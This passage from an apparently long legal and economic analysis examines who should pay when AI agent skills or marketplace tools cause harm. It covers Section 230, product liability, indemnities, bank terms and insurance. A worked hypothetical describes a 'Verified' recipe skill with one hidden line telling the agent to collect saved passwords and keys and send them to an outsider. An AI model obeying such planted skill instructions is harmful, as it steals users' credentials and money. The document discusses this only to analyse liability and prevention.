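Plaintiffs have also found a way to avoid Section 230 in lawsuits over gambling games. People who lost money on virtual slot machines sued Apple, Google and Meta, arguing that the games broke state gambling laws and that the companies sold the virtual chips and took a share. MediaPost's *Tech Platforms Can't Shake Suit Over Casino Apps* traces the dispute to 2020. An early appeal failed on procedural grounds in May 2024. In 2025 the trial judge, Edward Davila, refused to dismiss any of the rewritten claims under Section 230, because they concerned the companies' role as payment processors.

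Davila let the companies appeal immediately, and the main briefs were filed between April and July 2026. Apple (2026) argues that its payment system is a "neutral tool", open to lawful and unlawful apps alike, and that Davila's ruling has no natural limit. EPIC, supporting the plaintiffs, replies that a shop that profits from illegal goods is not acting as a publisher. EPIC lists no decision yet. Most agent marketplaces give tools away, so a ruling against Apple would affect them little at first, but it would matter to an operator that began selling tools and taking a commission.

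Victims can also sue over a platform's own design. In Lemmon v. Snap (2021), the parents of young men who died in a high-speed car crash blamed a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. They said users believed the app would reward them for driving faster than 100 miles an hour. The Ninth Circuit allowed the claim because Snap had designed the filter and could have made it safer without checking anyone's posts.

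Lemmon is still good law, but courts apply it narrowly. In Doe v. Facebook, decided on 3 November 2026, a woman argued that traffickers had reached her through Instagram. The Ninth Circuit rejected her claims that Meta should have verified users' identities and ages, because those checks were part of deciding what to publish. It also rejected claims over Instagram's recommendations and its failure to warn users about traffickers in general. But it allowed a claim that Meta lacked an adequate way to report trafficking, since Meta could improve its reporting tools without monitoring posts. The ruling is unpublished and not binding precedent, but it suggests that a California victim could not sue an operator for letting an anonymous attacker publish, though they might be able to sue if the operator's reporting tool did not work.

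Federal appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects a platform's recommendations. In Anderson v. TikTok (2024), the Third Circuit treated an algorithm's choice of videos for a ten-year-old as TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 does not protect. The Fourth Circuit took the opposite view in a 2025 case against Meta. A marketplace that promotes a harmful skill on its trending list would therefore face a greater risk of liability in Pennsylvania than in California.

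Courts have only begun to decide who is responsible for what an AI model writes. In March 2026, Section 230 did not bar a suit by investors who lost money to fake Facebook advertisements, because they alleged that the scammers had used Meta's generative AI tools (Bloomberg Government, *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims*, 2026). A similar suit failed the same week because the plaintiffs had not alleged that Meta helped create the advertisements (Eslinger, *Meta Gets Class Suit Over Scam Investment Ads Axed, For Now*, 2026). In July a judge dismissed two suits over Meta's AI tools because a federal securities law bars such state claims (Law360, *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*).

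By the same reasoning, an operator whose AI writes a skill's description could be partly responsible for it. An agent vendor is in an even weaker position, because its model often generates the harmful command itself from a few lines of a skill. The vendor would have to argue that the command was the skill author's content.

Operators also have to pay to litigate a Section 230 defense. Cope (2026), who works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends Section 230, explains in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that a service that loses on Section 230 in a trial court can no longer appeal immediately as of right. Early appeals are still possible with permission, which Davila gave in the casino case. A volunteer-run catalogue without that permission might have to settle a weak claim because it could not afford a long case.

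### When Amazon counts as the seller

Product liability law lets an injured person sue the seller of a defective product without proving carelessness. Several courts have considered whether Amazon is a seller when another business offers the goods on its site, and they reached different answers in the best-known cases.

| Case | What happened | Ruling | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oberdorf v. Amazon, federal appeals court applying Pennsylvania law, 2019 | A dog collar broke and the leash sprang back, blinding a woman in one eye | Amazon was a seller | The full court set the ruling aside to hear the case again, and the parties settled in 2020 |
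| Bolger v. Amazon, California appeals court, 2020 | A replacement laptop battery exploded and burned its buyer | Amazon could be liable without fault | The state's Supreme Court declined to review it |
| McMillan v. Amazon, Texas Supreme Court, 2021 | A toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control | Amazon was not a seller | Still the rule in Texas |

States disagree mainly because they define a seller differently. The Texas court read the state's statute as covering only businesses that at some point hold title to the product. Amazon had stored and delivered the remote control but never owned it. The California court developed its rule from earlier cases and considered the law's purpose. Amazon had taken the payment, stored and shipped the battery, and could press suppliers to make safer goods. It might also be the only business the buyer could reach. In Oberdorf, neither the victim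 nor Amazon could find the seller.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) took the broader view in July 2024, when it voted unanimously that Amazon was a distributor of more than 400,000 dangerous items, including faulty carbon monoxide detectors. It based this on Amazon's control of everything from payment to returns for goods in its fulfilment programme, according to reasoning quoted by Consumer Reports. Amazon sued, arguing that the Commission had stretched an unclear statute instead of writing a general rule (Amazon, 2025). A federal court in Maryland ruled for the CPSC on 24 November 2026. The order concerns recalls, so it does not itself compensate anyone. Morningstar's *Judge Dismisses Amazon Challenge to Consumer Product Safety Commission Orders* (2026) reports Amazon's reply that it is committed to removing unsafe products.

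These rulings carry over poorly to agent tools. No marketplace owns the skills it lists, which would probably defeat such a claim in Texas. ClawHub stores and delivers files, somewhat as Amazon does with goods, but earns no commission on free ones. The California court also held that Section 230 did not protect Amazon, because the claim rested on Amazon's role in supplying a battery. A skill consists entirely of information from someone else, so an operator has a much better argument that supplying it is publishing.

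### Is software a product?

American courts have no single answer to whether software counts as a product. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law, defines products mainly as tangible goods but includes other things when people distribute and use them in a similar way. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people nearly died after relying on a mushroom guide, and the Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them like instruments. It suggested that faulty software might also be a product.

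People can read a skill like the mushroom guide, but an agent follows it more as a pilot follows a chart. Even if a skill counts as a product, a publisher that gives skills away as a hobby could avoid strict liability, which applies only to people in the business of supplying products.

An agent itself looks more like a product. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a Florida federal judge allowed product liability claims over a chatbot's design to proceed after a teenager's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

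Even if a court classifies a tool as a product, strict liability usually does not cover purely financial loss, and neither does the EU directive. Someone whose agent deletes family photos would argue that the files were property. Someone who lost money through a stolen password would normally have to bring another claim, such as negligence or misrepresentation, and negligence claims for purely financial loss are also limited.

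### What publishers promise the operator

Operators also use contracts to shift losses onto publishers. Anthropic's directory terms require anyone who submits a tool to indemnify the company for losses from claims connected with the tool or with users' interactions with it. The terms set no upper limit on this indemnity. The publisher also promises that the tool complies with the law and Anthropic's directory policy, and must keep a channel for security reports and investigate those reports with reasonable care.

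Anthropic promises much less in return. It may review or test tools at any time but accepts no duty to monitor them. It may remove a tool at any time and for any reason without owing the publisher anything. It can also change the terms without notice, and publishers accept the changes by staying in the directory.

The OpenAI plugin guidelines are listing rules and contain no indemnity, so any indemnity would have to come from a separate agreement. Besides the identity check, they require publishers to give users a support contact and to avoid implying that OpenAI endorses the plugin. Violations can lead to removal. ClawHub's acceptable-use rules, published by OpenClaw, also contain no indemnity. Among other things, they ban tools that spend money without clear human approval and commands that download and run a program that is hard to inspect.

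A publisher's indemnity is worth only what the operator can collect. Suppose a theft costs an operator $200,000 in legal fees and settlement. A software company with insurance might repay all of it. A verified student with $3,000 in savings could repay little, and the operator might spend more than that trying to collect. An anonymous publisher would probably repay nothing. The operator could ask a court to order GitHub to hand over the account's details, but an attacker is likely to have used a false name and a stolen or rented account.

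The indemnity does more to discipline honest companies, which may buy insurance or test their tools better because of it. It gives victims nothing directly, because they are not parties to the contract and it repays the operator only after somebody has made a claim against the operator.

### Bills and state laws

The most active new laws for app stores are about children. Texas requires stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app or buys something in one. A federal judge blocked the law in December 2025, shortly before it was due to take effect. An appeals court lifted the block in May 2026 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Allows Texas To Enforce Law Restricting App Downloads*, 2026), and the US Supreme Court declined to restore it in July (ABC News, *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law*, 2026). The law therefore applies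 while the constitutional challenge continues (Cobler and Nguyen, *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect*, 2026).

Utah passed the first such law in 2025, and Louisiana soon followed. California's law, which starts in January 2027, instead has the operating system pass an age signal to apps. The Texas law applies to stores that supply apps to mobile devices, so it probably does not cover a catalogue of skills for laptops. It is less clear whether it covers a plugin directory inside a phone app. The dispute over the Texas law still matters to agent marketplaces because it will help decide how far a state can require a store to check people before they download software.

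In Congress, senators have proposed both more and less liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and let people harmed by them sue the developers in federal court. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would shield developers from some suits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish enough about how the systems work. A bill from Durbin and Lindsey Graham would repeal Section 230 after two years. None of the three appears to have become law, and any that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse.

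States have moved further, mostly by removing defences. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or blame the victim's own carelessness. Utah has a similar rule for breaches of consumer law committed through generative AI. The Texas law on AI systems, also in force since January 2026, leaves enforcement to the state's attorney general, so victims cannot sue under it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal them, but it makes their future less certain.

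### A verified skill that steals credentials

Suppose a retired teacher in Sacramento installs a free skill for sorting recipes. The marketplace labels the skill "Verified", which according to its help page means that staff have checked it for security. Staff only tested the recipe sorting and ran a malware scan. One line in the skill tells the agent to collect saved passwords and keys and send them to an outside address. A thief uses them to steal $40,000 in cryptocurrency from the teacher. Another user had reported the skill five days earlier, but nobody at the marketplace had opened the report.

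| Defendant | Claim | Main defence | Open point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Fraud, theft and unauthorised access to a computer | None of any weight | Whether anyone can find the publisher or collect the money |
| Operator | The Verified label was misleading | Section 230, and the small print | Whether the label is the operator's own statement |
| Operator | It reviewed the skill carelessly and ignored the report | Section 230 | Whether the reporting system itself was defective |
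| Agent vendor | The agent sent out passwords without asking | The user approved the skill, and her loss was purely financial | Whether Section 230 covers an agent's actions |
| Code host | It stored the skill | Section 230 | Few |

Her best chance of recovering money from someone she can identify is a claim based on the label. Under Diep, she would argue that Section 230 does not apply to the word "Verified" or the help page because the operator wrote them. The operator would cite the September ruling for Google and say that the label merely records its decision to list the skill. Her argument looks stronger than the Google plaintiffs' because the label is a statement about one tool, while theirs concerned a whole store.

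She would then have to prove that the statement was false, that the operator had no reasonable basis for it, and that she relied on it. California's main consumer statute protects people who buy or lease something, and she paid nothing, so she would probably sue for negligent misrepresentation. Her claim has support in Hanberry v. Hearst (1969), in which a California court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had put its seal of approval on them. That injury was physical, but in Bily v. Arthur Young (1992) the state's Supreme Court allowed similar claims for financial loss by people whom an auditor had meant to influence, and a marketplace label is also meant to influence users.

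If the operator had stated next to the label that verification was not a security audit, as Anthropic does in its own documentation, she would struggle to show that the label had misled her. A caution that appeared only in the user terms would protect the operator less. Those terms might also cap damages, as Apple's do, although California does not let a company contract out of liability for its own fraud.

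The operator's failure to open the report would help her claim less than it would in Europe. Under Zeran, the operator keeps its immunity even if it leaves the skill online after a complaint. After Doe v. Facebook, she could argue that the operator's reporting system was inadequate, but she would still need to show that it owed her a duty to provide a better one and that a working system would have removed the skill before the theft.

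She would rely on Lemmon against the agent vendor, arguing that a safely designed agent asks before it sends passwords to a stranger. The vendor could reply that someone else wrote the skill text that caused the harm. In California it could not use the agent's autonomy as a defense, but it could still point to any confirmation prompts she had switched off. If one company ran both the agent and the marketplace, she could combine the two claims, and a jury would hear about the label and the missing prompt together.

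A regulator could act against a marketplace operator even if no user sued. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission charged TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites, with failing to carry out the yearly checks it advertised. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. An operator that labels tools "Verified" without doing the checks it describes could face the same charge.

The answer could change if the harmful line was added in a later update, because the operator could argue that the label was true of the version it reviewed. A label showing the version and the review date, as Xiong and Zhang recommend, would support that defence. A permanent badge on the listing would weaken it, because most users would take the badge to cover the version they were about to install.

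## Deciding who should pay for harm

When a skill steals someone's passwords, the victim usually bears the loss because the thief has disappeared, the EU's new directive does not cover stolen money, and Section 230 protects most American marketplaces. Lawmakers could shift the loss to whoever caused the harm, whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, whoever has the money to pay, or whoever can spread the cost over many people.

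These tests often point to different parties. The thief caused the harm but won't pay. The marketplace operator could probably have prevented it more cheaply than the victim. A large agent vendor can pay and recover the money through slightly higher subscription prices, but it may never have heard of the skill.

The idea of finding the party that could prevent harm most cheaply comes from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued that the law should minimize the total of three costs: accidents and the precautions against them, the hardship of victims who bear large losses alone, and the expense of running the legal system. A loss should therefore often fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", even if that party did nothing wrong, because it will then take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. ICLE, an American law and economics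 think tank, notes that courts sometimes hold intermediaries responsible for other people's actions on this ground. It describes the near-complete immunity under Section 230 as a departure from the normal rules.

Courts rarely know enough to identify the cheapest cost avoider. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed that courts ask the easier question of who was in the best position to compare the cost of the harm with the cost of preventing it, and to act on that comparison. A user can avoid all harm from skills by installing none, but has no way to tell whether a particular skill is worth the risk.

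### Who would pay for a $10,000 check?

In this invented example, a skill has 500 users, and each would lose $2,000 if it were harmful, for a total of $1 million. The chance of that is 4%, so the expected harm (the loss multiplied by its probability) is $40,000. A thorough check costs $10,000 and cuts the chance to 1%, which reduces the expected harm to $10,000. Somebody should run the check, because it prevents $30,000 of expected harm for $10,000.

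A publisher that has to compensate users and owns $1 million would run the check, which costs about $10,000. A publisher with $100,000 would not, because it can't lose more than it has, and the check would cut its expected payment by only $3,000, from $4,000 to $1,000. The check is worth paying for only if the publisher has more than about $333,000. A publisher nobody can find expects to pay nothing.

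The table assumes that the publisher has vanished or has no money, that the operator and the agent vendor can both pay, and that claims cost nothing to bring.

| Who bears the loss | Their expected cost without the check | Their expected cost with it | Who runs the check | Expected loss left with users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher only | $0 | $10,000 | Nobody | $40,000 |
| Users | $80 each | $10,020 for a user who pays for it alone | Nobody | $40,000 |
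| Operator, if it ignores a report | $0 if it acts on reports | $10,000 | Nobody | Up to $40,000 |
| Operator, if it skipped the check | $40,000 | $10,000 | Operator | $10,000 |
| Operator, strictly | $40,000 | $20,000 | Operator | $0 |
| Agent vendor, strictly | $40,000 | $20,000 | Agent vendor | $0 |

The check is worth $60 to each user, so no user would pay $10,000 for it, and 500 strangers can't easily pool their money. An operator can run one check for all of them, and it will do so whether the law makes it pay for every loss or only for those that follow a skipped check. The choice between these rules determines who bears the remaining $10,000 in losses. Hua and Spier (2023) likewise find in *Platform Liability Rules* that both strict liability and negligence can lead platforms to take efficient precautions.

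The agent vendor may be able to prevent the harm at lower cost than the marketplace operator. If the vendor could achieve the same reduction in harm with a sandbox costing $2,000 per skill, a liable operator would gain by paying the vendor to build one. But they would have to agree on a price, and the sandbox would also protect customers of rival marketplaces that had paid nothing. Making the vendor liable avoids that negotiation.

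A 4% chance of harm is far above the roughly 0.16% rate that researchers have confirmed in large catalogues. At 0.16%, even a perfect check of this skill would save only $1,600. A liable operator would therefore scan everything cheaply and keep the $10,000 check for skills with many users or dangerous access. A law requiring the thorough check for every skill would waste most of the money.

### What economic models predict

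Platforms have some reason to police their sellers even without liability, because cheated buyers may leave. Lefouili and Madio (2022), in *The economics of platform liability*, explain that this incentive is weaker when buyers have nowhere else to go, and that platforms tend to ignore harm to people who don't use them. Agent tools can cause a lot of this kind of harm. When the postmark-mcp server leaked its users' outgoing emails, it also exposed the people they were writing to.

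Lefouili and Madio also describe side effects of making platforms pay for harm. A platform may pass the cost on as higher fees, so some sellers leave, and buyers may follow because they have less choice. It may remove lawful listings in a "grey area" because it loses little from a mistaken removal. It may start selling its own products in place of other sellers', as an agent vendor could by building popular skills into the agent. Large companies can absorb these costs more easily than new ones, so liability may protect large companies from competition even though it was meant to discipline them.

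Suppose the invented skill is free and worth $100 to each of its 500 users, or $50,000 in total. After expected harm, listing it produces a net benefit of $10,000 without a check and $30,000 with one. But a strictly liable operator that earns nothing from the skill would pay $20,000 to list it, so it would do better to refuse, and the users would get nothing. In this case strict liability is worse than no liability. The operator would list the skill if it could collect $20,000 from the publisher or $40 from each user. A hobbyist won't pay $20,000 to give something away, so small publishers would disappear first.

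*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) models a platform that hosts safe and harmful firms. Harmful firms gain more from each interaction with a user but cause more damage. The platform charges firms a price and can pay for audits that detect some of the harmful ones. If harmful firms can pay for all the damage they cause, holding them liable is enough. If they can't, making the platform liable leads it to raise its price or audit more. A higher price drives out harmful firms only if they are less willing to pay than safe ones. Malware distributors are usually willing to pay more than hobbyist developers, so a plugin marketplace has to audit.

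In this model, the best level of liability can be less than the full harm. In another invented example, an honest publisher gains $10 from each installation, while a harmful one gains $40 but causes $100 of damage that it can't pay for. The operator charges $10 per installation. Blocking a harmful installation saves society $60, which is the $100 of damage less the publisher's $40 gain. An operator liable for the full $100 would save $90 by blocking it, after losing the $10 fee, so it would spend too much on audits. Liability of $70 would give the operator the right incentive, because its saving would then be $60, the same as society's.

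This argument depends on counting the harmful publisher's gain as a benefit to society. That is reasonable for a careless author of a useful skill, but hardly for a thief. If the thief's $40 gain doesn't count, blocking the installation saves society $100, so full liability is not excessive.

Hua and Spier find less need for platform liability where users choose each transaction, because risky products put buyers off and cost the platform money. Liability may be unnecessary if users understand the risks, bear all the harm and can see how carefully the platform checks products. Users choose which skills to install, but they can seldom see how carefully the platform checked them. In the model, some liability is then useful even if users understand the risks perfectly.

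The two analyses seem to disagree about mistaken removals. Lefouili and Madio worry that liable platforms will remove too much. Hua and Spier conclude that when audits sometimes block honest firms, the best level of liability is at least as high as when audits make no mistakes, because the platform loses revenue on each mistake and so audits too little. The platform they analyse earns money from every honest firm it keeps, but a free skill catalogue usually doesn't, so over-removal is a more serious danger for free catalogues than for shops that take a commission.

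*Platform Liability and Innovation* (Jeon, Lefouili and Madio, 2021) examines a rule that exempts a platform from liability if it screens sellers to a minimum standard and removes the copycats it finds. Under this rule, the platform's commission and the number of new products can each rise or fall. If innovation falls, everybody in the model loses, including buyers. The model assumes that buyers know when they are getting a copy and that the copy doesn't harm them, so the results apply better to cheap imitations of legitimate skills than to malware. The paper also describes a model by Zennyo in which making a platform pay for defective goods can reduce the variety of sellers.

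Others are more confident that liability would help. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) argues that economics does not justify broad immunity, because many wrongdoers can't pay and platforms can now monitor automatically. It cites research on medical devices which found that, on average, high liability did more to create demand for new technology than to discourage innovation. But Jeon and colleagues cite a later study by the same medical device researchers, which found that increased liability risk for medical implants significantly reduced innovation further down the supply chain. Neither study concerns online marketplaces, and Lefouili and Madio acknowledge a lack of empirical evidence about platforms.

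### The case for and against each party

The publisher wrote the tool, knows most about it and can fix it. In Hua and Spier's model, publishers would bear the whole loss if they could always pay. Marketplaces already try to shift losses to publishers by contract, as Anthropic does by requiring an indemnity. But the worst publishers hide, and most of the others have little money. Strict liability would also frighten students and hobbyists who share free work, which is one reason the EU exempts non-commercial open-source software.

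Spier and Van Loo's argument applies most strongly to the operator, which can check a tool once for everybody, compare it with thousands of others and notice when several accounts upload the same thing. But an operator sees little of what happens after installation, and many catalogues have no income. A volunteer catalogue with 1,000 skills like the one in the example, 0.16% of them harmful, would face expected claims of $1.6 million. Its owners would close it or list only tools by people they knew.

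One argument for making commercial agent vendors pay is that they can absorb losses that volunteers can't. A vendor with two million subscribers could cover the $1.6 million at 80 cents per subscriber. It also controls the sandbox, the confirmation prompts and sometimes the means to disable a harmful tool. In the European Parliament's October debate, the Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which "we hold the manufacturer liable", as Stanciuc reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has raised the idea of liability for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) summarises legal scholars' case for using product liability against developers, or making them hand over profits they earned unjustly at others' expense.

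*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that because an agent receives its tools' results and decides whether to accept them, the agent is responsible for rejecting false ones. This standard is demanding because an agent might notice a weather tool asking for passwords, but not a remote server that returns an accurate summary and secretly keeps the document.

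The main objection to vendor liability is that it would give vendors a good reason to block every tool they had not approved, and with it the kind of power over developers that Apple has. Another objection is that some agents are free projects with no subscribers to share the cost. A law could exempt these projects by covering only companies that sell an agent or a service built on one.

A company that deploys an agent could be made to pay for harm the agent causes, since the company chooses the agent's tools and permissions, profits from its work and can buy insurance. *The Agent Economy* (2026) calls this kind of rule "sponsor liability" and says that it fits existing law, but objects that sponsors would keep tight control and so limit what their agents can do. Tight control seems more like a benefit when an agent can read a firm's client files. However, a ten-person accountancy firm is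 barely better than a consumer at judging a skill.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) raises a different objection, that making the person behind an agent pay deters nothing when that person could not practicably have prevented the harm. It proposes placing agents inside limited-liability companies, whose owners would still have to pay in some cases. For Calabresi, deterrence is only one reason to shift a loss, and a large company that could not have prevented the harm may still be better able to bear the loss than the victim. A limited-liability company with no money would also recreate the problem of the publisher who can't pay. The paper accepts that experience may show owners should pay more often.

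The user agreed to the installation and can decline a risky action. If users recovered every loss, some would stop reading warnings. But an agent chooses how to carry out a request, and *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that a general prompt therefore doesn't establish the user's direct liability. *Acting with AI* (2026) similarly divides responsibility among the user, the developer and the system's design.

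*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes a sensible way to divide responsibility. Account holders are responsible for fraudulent instructions and for knowingly overriding required warnings, while agent providers are responsible for actions outside the user's permission and for unsafe automation under their control. The paper presents this as one possible division because its economic model does not produce a single best rule.

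### JPMorgan's terms for customers with agents

The American bank JPMorgan Chase leaves much of the risk with the user. Its *Terms of use* make anyone who uses an AI agent on its systems "responsible for any actions or errors" that result when the agent misunderstands instructions, even if the agent "exceeds the authority you gave it". Agents must identify themselves as AI, and the bank may block them at its sole discretion.

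*You don't want rogue agents* (Hong, 2026) reported that on 13 October 2026 the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said it would not let in just any outside agent. *Agents IA* (ActuIA, 2026) reported that the bank warned the same day that customers who give an agent their login details would bear the losses. The published clause is slightly weaker than that warning, as it makes users responsible for an agent's mistakes but does not mention refunds. The terms also state that they do not reduce the bank's legal obligations.

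Those obligations matter because US law limits consumers' losses from electronic transfers they did not authorise, and a bank can't remove that limit by contract. If a skill steals a password and a thief uses it, the limit should normally protect the customer. It is less clear whether the limit applies when the agent itself makes the wrong payment, because the law generally treats a payment as authorised if the customer gave the person making it access to the account.

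JPMorgan can fairly argue that it did not choose the agent or its tools and can't inspect them. But the customer can't inspect them either, and the clause does nothing to make the agent vendor add a confirmation step before payments. A customer whose agent obeyed a malicious skill would still have to pursue the vendor or the marketplace operator separately. *Delegation Rights* also proposes limiting the bank's freedom to refuse agents, by making platforms responsible for arbitrarily excluding certified ones.

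Limiting what an agent can do may work better than arguing over its mistakes. Hong reports that the German bank Scalable Capital lets customers trade through assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, but customers must approve the trades and the assistants cannot make payments or withdraw money.

### A safe harbour with conditions

A law could exempt operators from liability if they verify publishers' identities, scan submissions and remove harmful tools quickly. Lefouili and Madio discuss such exemptions and suggest that large platforms might also have to pay when nobody can find or prosecute the wrongdoer. That would give operators a reason to collect publishers' real names, though a real name doesn't help a victim if the publisher can't pay.

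Operators would know what compliance costs, which is an advantage over strict liability, but they would have little reason to do more than the conditions require. If the condition were a scan, people harmed by a tool that the scan missed would get nothing from the operator. The most sensitive scanner in the ClawHub audit missed about 39% of the skills that human reviewers flagged. The conditions should therefore get stricter as a tool's access and number of users grow, and any removal deadline should run from the first credible report, unlike the one in the UK's voluntary code.

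Lighter conditions for small catalogues would help volunteers, but Lefouili and Madio warn that illegal material may then move to small platforms. They suggest encouraging large platforms to share their data and detection technology. Agent marketplaces could start by sharing the digital fingerprints of every removed skill, which would take little effort.

The conditions also need to protect publishers from hasty removals. A bill that Representative Becca Balint introduced in July 2026 responds to complaints that dominant marketplaces treat small sellers "without sufficient transparency or due process". The trade group NetChoice opposes the bill over concerns about counterfeiters in *The Online Sellers’ Bill of Rights Has a Counterfeiter Problem*. An operator could address both concerns by hiding a suspicious tool immediately and giving its publisher reasons and a prompt appeal.

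An agent vendor could have a similar safe harbour if it used sandboxing and required confirmation before risky actions. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) notes that following robust best practices can sometimes shield a developer from liability.

### Shared liability, insurance and funds

Splitting a loss among everyone who could have prevented it can leave none of them with enough reason to act, even though it seems fair. In the $10,000 example, suppose the operator, agent vendor, code host and deploying company each owe a quarter of the loss. Without the check, each expects to pay $10,000. A party that ran the check alone would pay $12,500, which covers the check and a quarter of the remaining harm, so none would run it unless they agreed to share the cost. With only two parties, either would save money by running the check, although each might wait for the other to do it.

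A better rule would divide liability according to what each party controls. The operator would pay when a reasonable check would have caught the tool, and the vendor would pay when a reasonable sandbox or prompt would have stopped the damage. If both failed, the victim could collect the full amount from either, and the two would settle their shares between themselves. Courts would have to decide what was reasonable in each case, which is expensive for a $2,000 loss.

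Compulsory insurance would compensate victims even if the publisher had vanished. In *The Agent Economy*, the insurer pays the victim and then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Insurers could also charge less for tools that had passed a check. Insuring a single free skill with a 0.16% chance of causing $1 million of harm would cost at least $1,600, which is too much for most hobbyists. The vendor could instead insure the whole catalogue. If administration added a quarter to the $1.6 million of expected claims, the vendor would pay $2 million a year, or $1 for each of its two million subscribers.

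One campaign can put hundreds of malicious skills into a catalogue at once, as ClawHavoc did, and many claims would then arrive together. Insurers would probably cap what they paid for a single campaign. A compensation fund paid for by agent vendors could cover losses above the cap and handle small claims without a lawsuit. Each vendor's levy should rise with the harm done through its agent, because a flat levy would do little to prevent harm. The fund would also have to guard against false claims, because someone could move cryptocurrency to a second wallet and report it stolen.

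*The Agent Economy* also proposes that agents post a deposit as security for any harm they cause, and marketplaces could ask the same of publishers. Hua and Spier find that a bond or non-refundable fee can help deter harmful firms, but that the platform still needs to do some auditing. In the example, the deposit would have to exceed $333,000 to persuade a publisher with no other assets to run the check, and nearly all publishers would be unable to post that much.

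### Strict liability for verified tools

Another option is to make an operator pay when a tool it labelled as verified turns out to be harmful, even if the operator was careful. Unlabelled tools would stay under the ordinary rules, so a volunteer catalogue could avoid the extra liability by not labelling tools as verified.

Operators might stop verifying skills under the new rule. In the running example, verifying the skill costs $10,000 today. Under the new rule, the operator would also expect to pay $10,000 in compensation, since a 1% chance of harm remains, for a total of $20,000. An operator that gains $15,000 from the label, perhaps through extra subscriptions, would verify the skill now but not under the new rule. Its users would then lose a check that saves them $30,000.

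A guarantee also makes a label more valuable. The promise of compensation is worth $20 to each user, or the same $10,000 in total. If users understood this and the operator could charge for it, the rule would not discourage verification. But most directories are free and few users would compare guarantees, so some operators would probably verify fewer tools.

The rule would also discourage operators from labeling skills "verified" after a weak check. Today, an operator could run a $100 scan that leaves the chance of harm at 4% and still use the label. Strict liability would raise the expected cost of doing so to $40,100, twice the cost of checking properly. Operators would issue fewer labels, but those labels would be more reliable. Whether users would be safer overall depends on how many of today's labels follow a serious check, which operators don't publish.

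Lawmakers could soften the effect on honest operators by capping compensation, provided the cap isn't too low. With a cap of $500 per user, a thorough check and its remaining liability would cost the operator $12,500, while the $100 scan and its liability would cost $10,100, so the operator would choose the scan. The two cost the same at a cap of $660. At $1,000, the thorough check costs $15,000 and the scan $20,100, so the operator would again choose the thorough check, and the cap would still halve the added liability.

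The rule would need to cover any badge or wording that ordinary users would take as a promise of safety, or operators would replace "Verified" with "Recommended". It would also need to override small-print disclaimers that verification is not a security audit. The guarantee should apply to the exact version the operator reviewed, and the agent should stop showing the label as soon as an unreviewed update arrives.
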